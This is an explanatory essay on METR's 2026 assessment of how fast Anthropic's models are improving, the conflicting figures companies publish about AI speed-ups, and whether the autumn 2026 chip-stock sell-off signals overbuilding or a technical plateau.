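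Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study for which METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

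Anthropic could also remove confidential information from the published assessment, but METR could say where it had done so. Anthropic had more power over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it could have vetoed. It did not veto that review or remove anything from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of improvement at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team held this view, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. A summary by AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not limit the claim to such tasks.

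The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The gap may be partly because Anthropic progressed slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive.

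METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without that help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but most of its other reasons are secret because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

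METR may have reasons to be lenient, since it depends on AI companies for access. But in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the team's expectations probably don't explain why it found one.

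### Twelve times faster, or less than two

Published figures for how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic differed widely during 2026. Mowshowitz recalls the figure in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, and Brinsa reports those from the October staff polls.

| What the figure measures | Figure | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic, in the June post |
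| Research staff's median estimate of their own output, March | 4 times | Anthropic, in the June post |
| Overall progress, August | Less than 2 times | Anthropic, in its risk report |
| Speed-up, late September | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in a safety document |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed, October | 12 times | METR, from informal polls |
| Progress on well-specified tasks, October | 2 times | METR |

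These figures can all be roughly right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why researchers must speed up much more than progress does. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

If better methods and more training compute each contributed half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, and only labour speeds up, labour must become nine times as effective to triple the pace of improvement, because that pace grows with the square root of labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

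A company can therefore choose an impressive figure or a modest one without lying. Anthropic gave the general public the larger figures in June and used the smaller ones in documents about risk. Its safety policy required it to measure overall progress in the risk report, but it did not have to put the code count near the top of the June post.

### Reasons to say less

A safety policy that promises extra precautions once a company's AI reaches some level gives the company a reason to believe, and to say, that it hasn't got there yet. Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. Progress must be running, or the company must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the faster progress. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already met both conditions, and four days later the company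 said that it had.

How much a company loses by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold depends on what it has promised. Nolan reports that in February Anthropic dropped its main promise never to train a model until it could be sure its safeguards were good enough. Crossing a threshold now constrains the company less, so it has less reason to understate what its models can do.

Firms may also withhold information to avoid helping rivals. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. Withholding this information resembles the AI hushing that Ju studied. It could also cost Anthropic money if investors would have paid more for shares after seeing the full evidence. But investors can't tell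 whether the redactions also hid facts that would have made progress look less impressive. METR, which saw the original material, described what it could of the important redactions. Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain the full report.

Companies also have a reason to understate what their models can do when a government can stop a release. After officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, every American developer knew the government had this power. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer in this position would like officials to think its next model is only a small advance, even while it promotes the model to customers as a major one.

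### The delay of November 2026

A warning is more believable from a company that gives something up because of it. Anthropic appears to be doing this by delaying training for at least six weeks and pausing general releases until its misuse filters improve. It announced both measures twelve days after pricing its shares. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay, which pushes the main training run to January, and that smaller-scale research would continue.

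The training delay seems to make little difference to the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of six weeks.

Judging whether Anthropic is sincere, though, requires knowing what the delay costs the company. Its compute bill for the twelve months after September is $70.7 billion, or about $8 billion for six weeks. The delay must cost far less than that, because only some of those computers would have trained the new model, and the company can use them for other work in the meantime. The pause on releases may cost more, since customers who want something newer can go to OpenAI, whose best model roughly ties with Anthropic's.

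Even a selfish company might have made both decisions. Releasing a model with poor filters could bring lawsuits or another forced withdrawal, and a company whose next model had technical problems could present the delay as caution. Outsiders can partly check for this in 2027 by testing whether the delayed model improves on its predecessors as much as earlier models did on theirs.

### Who hears what

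A company gains most by impressing people who might buy its shares, and it can do so with predictions that nobody can yet check. Customers care more about what a model can do today, and a firm that exaggerates this may lose them within weeks. Recruits may respond to talk of both power and danger, as Coxon did when he chose Anthropic for its safety reputation.

An AI company gains by making its models sound weaker to officials who can block a release, evaluators who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and rivals who might copy its methods. A firm that wants rules for the whole industry has reason to tell lawmakers that AI will soon be very powerful, but a firm that fears rules for its own products has reason to play this down.

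Since all these people can read the same public post, a company does best with a message that suits most of them, which is that today's models are fairly safe but much more powerful ones are coming. Investors hear that there will be growth, and officials hear no reason to withdraw a product now. Hubinger said roughly this in September, when he called the risk from current models low. The message may also be true, since METR agreed with the company about the July models. The pause on releases is harder to explain as salesmanship, because Anthropic was admitting that its filters were not yet good enough for the models it had to sell next.

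## How to tell an overbuilt market from a stalled technology

Chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of their value between the end of September and the end of November 2026. Diamandis (2026), in *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story*, noticed that people had stopped talking about how fast AI was advancing and started asking whether the industry was about to collapse. The two questions are easy to confuse because a technical plateau would hurt most investments in AI. But investors can also lose money on a technology that keeps improving if they pay for more of it than customers will buy at a profitable price.

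### How industries overbuild

Capital-cycle analysis is a way of judging an industry's future profits by how much it is building. The London firm Marathon Asset Management used it to choose shares, and the financial historian Edward Chancellor edited two collections of the firm's letters to clients, *Capital Account* (2004) and *Capital Returns* (2015). Marathon thought investors focused mostly on forecasting demand, which is hard, and neglected supply, which they can often foresee because factories take years to build.

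The cycle starts when an industry earns unusually high returns, which attract investment. New capacity takes time to build, so prices stay high and firms order even more. When much of that capacity arrives at once, prices and returns fall. Lenders withdraw, weak firms fail or merge, and nobody builds much until scarcity pushes returns up again.

Each firm may be acting sensibly even if the market is overbuilt. 凤凰网 describes AI investment as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that doesn't build may lose the market to rivals that do, but if every company builds, they may all have too much capacity.

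Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total also grows at that rate, and the rent for a given amount of computing falls by 40% a year as chips improve, customers would have to spend 50% more every year to rent all of it (2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5). Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than that, but the whole industry's revenue would have to grow by 50% a year.

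Some statistical evidence supports watching supply. In 2008, Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill found that US companies whose assets grew fastest later had much lower share returns than those whose assets grew slowest. This finding is an average over many companies and industries. It is a reason to be wary of a building boom, but it doesn't show when one will end.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez gives finance a more constructive role. She describes five revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton mills to information technology, each lasting roughly half a century. In the first phase, installation, investors chasing quick gains overbuild the new infrastructure, and a crash follows. In the second phase, deployment, businesses across the economy learn to use that infrastructure. In her account, a crash usually comes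 before a technology's most productive decades. Authers (2025), in *Assume AI Bubble. What Difference Would It Make?*, points out that canals, railways, cars and the internet all began with bubbles that burst.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, says "bubbles are great" because they move huge amounts of money into new technology. LIMS's *AI’s double bubble trouble* quotes him and responds that AI is probably in two bubbles at once, an industrial one that may leave something useful and a speculative one that won't.

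Perez has only five cases, and she dated the phases of each after she knew how they had turned out. It's also unclear where AI belongs in her scheme. She wrote in 2024 that AI is part of the information revolution that began in the 1970s, whose installation boom ended with the crash of 2000. If so, her theory is of little use for predicting whether today's investors will lose money.

### Four combinations

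AI may or may not keep improving, and the money invested in it may or may not earn an adequate return, meaning at least what investors could have expected from something else equally risky. Each of the four combinations has happened before with some technology:

| | Investors earned an adequate return | Investors did not |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continued | Cloud computing after 2006. Amazon kept adding services, and by the late 2010s they made most of its operating profit. | Fibre-optic networks around 2000. Traffic kept growing, but many of the builders went bankrupt. |
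| Progress stalled | Office software after about 2000. Word processors changed little for most users, and Microsoft kept making large profits from them. | Expert systems in the 1980s. They proved hard to extend, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed. |

Expert systems were AI programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. Companies found the rules expensive to maintain and of little use outside the problems they were written for. But the market for the specialized computers that ran these programs collapsed in 1987 partly because cheaper general-purpose machines could by then do the same work, so even in this case some of the losses came from progress in computer hardware.

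The case of office software suggests that a plateau wouldn't necessarily ruin investors in AI. If models stopped improving, developers could spend less on training new ones, and existing chips would stay useful for longer. But rivals would catch up and push prices down, and Anthropic would still have to meet its compute commitments.

Investors can get bad returns on a good technology, which people find hardest to believe while it is happening. Shares in Cisco, which makes internet equipment, fell from $80.06 in March 2000 to about $8.60 in October 2002, according to 凤凰网. Its revenue fell much less, and the internet went on to change the world much as its promoters had predicted.

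### Signs of a technical plateau

Epoch AI scaled its benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The record was 161 in June 2026, according to ProPakistani. OpenAI's Astra raised it to 169, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, above the pre-Astra trend, as Bogaart and colleagues report. The record thus rose 13 points in five months, compared with the trend of about 14 points a year that Epoch had estimated for the period since September 2024.

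If progress had stalled, several new models in a row would probably leave the record almost unchanged. A single weak release would not show a stall, since records come in jumps. The index could also flatten because its tests had become too easy. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, so that test can't measure much improvement beyond Astra. Safety restrictions can also lower scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, an older and weaker model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks.

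Scores on the Remote Labor Index have much more room to rise. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in October 2025, using freelance projects from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best AI system at the time did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% when Anthropic ran it at a high-effort setting, which uses more computing power. Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

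Because a project either passes or fails, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. Suppose every project has ten parts, and a client rejects it if any part is bad. A system that gets each part right 69% of the time will complete 2.4% of projects (0.69¹⁰). One that gets each part right 91.5% of the time will complete 41%. The score rises seventeenfold, while errors fall by almost three-quarters, a big but much less dramatic improvement. The score must also rise more slowly as it approaches 100%, whatever happens to the technology.

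Success on freelance projects may not carry over to a permanent job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is a reason to doubt that AI can already replace those employees, but it isn't evidence of a plateau, because testing the models at one moment doesn't show how quickly they were improving.

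Test questions written after a model was trained can't have leaked into its training text, and unsolved problems have no answer to leak. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that AI had not plateaued in mathematics by November 2026, though it has little bearing on other tasks, such as selling insurance. A new set of ordinary questions may be harder than the last, so a lower score can simply reflect harder questions.

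Progress can also mean doing the same work faster or for less money. In simulations by OpenAI, Astra succeeded on 72.6% of a set of computer tasks and took about 40 minutes on each, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Dividing the time by the success rate gives 55 minutes per completed task for Astra and 114 for Sol. Anthropic has also released cheaper models. Its Claude Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1 and works up to 30% faster, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

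Those prices are for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If the price of a token falls by 20% but a model writes twice as many tokens to solve a problem, the customer pays 60% more. A company may also cut prices to match a rival or because it is willing to lose money for a while, and neither kind of cut would be a sign of technical progress.

### Signs of overbuilding

| Sign | What one would expect if companies had overbuilt | How it can mislead |
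|---|---|---|
| Spending against revenue | Spending keeps outrunning what customers pay | Any growing business spends before it earns, and circular deals can inflate revenue |
| Use of installed chips | Many chips sit idle | Free users and a company's own experiments can keep chips busy without bringing in money |
| Rental prices | Rents fall faster than chips improve | Better chips lower the rent of old ones even when demand is booming |
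| Depreciation | Chips stop earning sooner than the accounts assume | Companies estimate the lifespan themselves, so identical chips can produce different profits |
| Debt issued | Companies borrow because operations no longer cover their spending | A strong company may borrow simply because it is cheap, and a weak one may use leases that don't appear as debt |
| Credit spreads, the extra interest that lenders charge over government bonds | Spreads widen sharply for most AI borrowers | Lenders may be nervous about the whole economy, or about one badly run firm |

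Alphabet's third-quarter results can support opposite conclusions. The company spent more than its operations brought in, but its cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and had about $561 billion of unfilled orders. 凤凰网 argues that the figure to watch is the return on new investment alone, since Google's search profits don't show whether the latest data centre will pay off. Some optimists put that return at about 20%. Sceptics reply that the orders are not yet cash, and that some of the customers depend on money from the same small circle of investors and suppliers.

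Forecasts of losses have also been too low. Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble* cited a projection that OpenAI would lose $14 billion in 2025. Its operating loss was nearly $21 billion, though the projection may have defined losses differently.

Progress in chip design can make an investment in chips lose money. Companies depreciate chips, which means they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. Suppose a company pays $12 billion for chips that bring in $3 billion a year after running costs. If it spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $2 billion a year and reports a yearly profit of $1 billion. If better chips make these worthless after three years, the true cost is $4 billion a year and the company is losing $1 billion a year.

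In October 2025, some analysts were reassured that AI investment came from cash flows rather than debt (Edwards, 2025, *AI isn’t in a bubble*). By July 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had built up $1.65 trillion of debt from data centres, eight times as much as four years earlier (Chivers, 2026, *Concerns grow over AI giants’ hidden debts*). If this debt grew at a steady rate, it was already about $1.1 trillion when the analysts spoke. They may have counted only ordinary loans and bonds, while the later worries also included hidden debts.

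By the autumn, lenders were clearly worried about the weaker borrowers. CoreWeave had sold notes at 9.625% in June, and by late October some of its bonds traded at yields of 15–16%, according to Diamandis. At a yield of 15.5%, a six-year bond paying CoreWeave's June rate would be worth about 78 cents on the dollar. Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk's SpaceX competes with those companies, but the yields suggest he was largely right. However, the $63 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, much of it backed by Broadcom, came in the same month, so lenders were still willing to finance AI when a financially strong company backed the debt.

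Idle capacity was harder to find. Anthropic was still paying extra for computing power at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that capacity was scarce. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that a lot of paid-for computing power would sit unused in 2027. His prediction is compatible with the earlier scarcity, because in a capital cycle shortages encourage the orders that later cause a glut.

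### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the shares of large chip companies, fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, a combined loss of 25.3%. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index had not done this since 2008. Its largest one-day losses in November were 12.3% on the 5th and 10.7% on the 20th.

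Between those two days, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which set the record on the capabilities index and nearly doubled the best scores of Astra and Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. Alpöge released the Riemann proof on the 20th. AI systems still failed most of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so if AI had stopped improving, a test like this should have shown it. Instead, the best score was rising quickly, which is strong evidence against the idea that chip shares fell because progress had stalled.

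In Bank of America's November survey, 169 investors managing $461 billion expressed worries about overbuilding and debt, not about a plateau in the technology. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one of the largest AI cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, as John (2026) reports in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 38% named the bonds of the largest AI cloud companies as the most likely source of a credit crisis. However, the investors answered after prices had dropped, and some may have been repeating explanations they had read. Share prices also depend on expectations, so investors might have been anticipating a plateau in 2027 that no test could yet detect.

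A plateau also doesn't explain well why some companies' shares did so much better than others. NVIDIA's shares fell 25% in November, while those of Broadcom, which helps Google make competing chips, fell less than 1%. Anthropic listed its shares in the middle of the sell-off and ended the month 28% above the offer price. Investors who thought models had stopped improving would probably have avoided a company that sells little else. This is only moderate evidence, because just a small fraction of Anthropic's shares could be traded and the price swung widely.

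Investors had other reasons to sell. In October they learned that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, not $70 billion, and at the end of the month Alphabet reported its spending. After the US midterm elections, they worried that companies would slow their data-centre spending. The chip index fell another 6.4% on 4 December, just after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was flat and almost 20% below its internal target (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). NVIDIA had also said that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Good news about current sales didn't help much. The index fell 3.6% on 15 October, days after the chipmaker TSMC reported 41% revenue growth (24/7 Wall St., *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level*, 2026).

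OpenAI's flat revenue is the most awkward of these facts for optimists, because its models improved over those two months. Some customers may have gone to competitors, but perhaps many don't need a more capable model enough to pay more for it.

Continued progress therefore doesn't show that the investment will pay off. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lasts five years, and completes 100 million tasks a year at $40 each. Each year it takes in $4 billion, spends $1 billion on running costs and loses $2 billion of its value, which leaves a profit of $1 billion, or 10% of the investment. Then a better model lets the same computers complete twice as many tasks. If competition cuts the price by 60%, to $16, annual revenue falls to $3.2 billion and the return falls to 2%. Customers get twice as much work for 20% less money, but the owner earns less than government bonds would have paid.

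### Earlier claims of a plateau

In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from training larger models on more text had levelled off.

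OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users were underwhelmed. By then, however, developers had found another way to make progress by training models to reason through a problem before answering, as o3 does. The leading score on Epoch's index rose by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, and the gloomy reports appeared in the middle of that period. The reports seem to have been roughly right about one method, but anyone who took them as evidence of a general plateau was proved wrong within weeks, when OpenAI announced o3.

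GPT-5 caused the next scare, in August 2025. According to Nate's Newsletter's *AI Bubble?*, the model disappointed many people, AI shares had a bad week, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a remark about bubbles. Many users compared GPT-5 with o3, released four months earlier, rather than with GPT-4, released more than two years earlier. Altman had also raised expectations by comparing using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Fifteen months later, the record on Epoch's index was 24 points higher. A company that promises too much can make real progress look like a stall.

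Two false alarms are too few to show that the next one will be false too, and every technology slows down eventually. But they do suggest that disappointment with one product, or one way of training models, is poor evidence that the whole field has stalled.

### When a better model lowers share prices

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and cost far less to use. On 27 January NVIDIA's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. A widely repeated training cost of under $6 million added to the alarm, but that figure covered only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model, not the research behind it.

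Many investors apparently reasoned that cheaper models would need fewer chips. If each task needs 90% less computing power, people must use AI for ten times as many tasks to keep demand for chips the same. Optimists replied that use does grow this much when something useful becomes cheap. The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more work for the engines to do.

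NVIDIA recovered and reached a value of $4 trillion in July 2025, which is consistent with the optimists' view, although developers were also spending more on training by then. Some investors may have been less worried about demand for chips than about competition from China. Either way, shares fell because a model was better than expected. Conversely, if developers could improve their models only by using far more computing power, chipmakers might profit greatly from slow technical progress.

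### Valuations against capability

The table sets the chip index beside the highest score any model had reached on Epoch's index by the same date:

| Date in 2026 | Record on Epoch's index | Chip index | Change in chip index since 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 161 | 14,635 | — |
| 30 September | 169 | 12,629 | −13.7% |
| 30 October | 169 | 10,689 | −27.0% |
| 30 November | 174 | 9,439 | −35.5% |

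The correlation between the two is −0.94, where −1 would mean that they moved in exactly opposite directions. This doesn't show that better AI makes chip shares fall, because the table starts on the day the chip index reached its record. The index had doubled between the end of 2025 and that day, while models were also improving, and it was still up 33% for the year after the autumn losses. Anything else that rose or fell steadily from June to November, such as the length of the day, would fit the fall in chip shares just as well.

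Private valuations provide even fewer data points because they change only when somebody invests. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO. AI capability also rose during those months, while chip shares fell.

A better study would measure the abnormal return just after each of many model releases. Suppose chip shares typically move by 4% a day for unrelated reasons, and a surprisingly good model moves them by 1%. Researchers would then need about 60 releases to tell the effect from chance. They would also need to know what investors had expected, since an expected model may have affected the price weeks earlier.

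Share prices may not reflect much forecasting. The investment firm GMO (2026) argues that investors rarely try to predict important change and mostly assume that current conditions will continue far into the future. Investors paid only 7.5 times earnings for shares in December 1974, during a deep recession, and a record 21 times in October 1929, when profits were strong, just before the crash.

### What analysts disagree about

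Most of the well-known sceptics accept that the technology is real. Ruchir Sharma thinks AI is spreading faster than any innovation since the Industrial Revolution and is also a bubble. He says bubbles have four signs: people pay too much, own too much, invest too much and borrow too much. In 虎嗅网's translation of his October 2026 essay, he notes that spending on US data-centre construction rose by about 50% in a year while other construction fell by 5%. He expects the boom to end when long-term interest rates rise and money becomes scarce.

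Sharma may be right about the bubble but of little help with timing. He had already warned in November 2025 that AI spending, as a share of the economy, was comparable to technology spending at the peak of the internet boom (Business Today, 2025). Anyone who sold chip shares at the end of that year missed a gain of 33%, even counting the autumn crash. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, quotes someone who couldn't say whether the market had reached its breaking point or was another quarter or half a percentage point away from it.

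Three days after Sharma's essay, Semafor technology journalist Reed Albergotti took the other side, arguing in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (2026) that money would not be what derails AI. The day before, his colleague Hoffman had reported in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026) that the industry's lenders were growing noticeably more fearful. Albergotti bases his case partly on demand, and in *AI is in a market of opportunity and uncertainty, not a bubble* (2025) he found it persuasive that AI companies were selling something customers couldn't get enough of. He also thinks speculation has little to do with a technology's economic benefits, and recalls in *Bubble or not, there’s nothing artificial about the AI boom* (2025) that people had trouble telling the two apart after the crash of 2000.

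Others describe the sell-off as a change in what investors reward. ifeng's *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整* (2026) argues that investors now want to see profits, and that models are still improving but in ways that excite the public less, such as reliability on long tasks. It predicts that the adjustment will last one to three years. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026) welcomes the change because he thinks too many companies bought AI for fear of falling behind. His firm helps companies use AI, so he stands to gain if they decide they need better plans rather than less AI.

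Sharma and Albergotti disagree mainly about whether AI companies can keep raising money until their revenue catches up. If the companies can't, overbuilding could cause a technical slowdown, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and train new models. The timing of a slowdown would help show its cause. If progress slowed only after companies had cut their spending, a lack of money would be the more likely cause, but if it slowed while they were still spending more each year, the technology would be.
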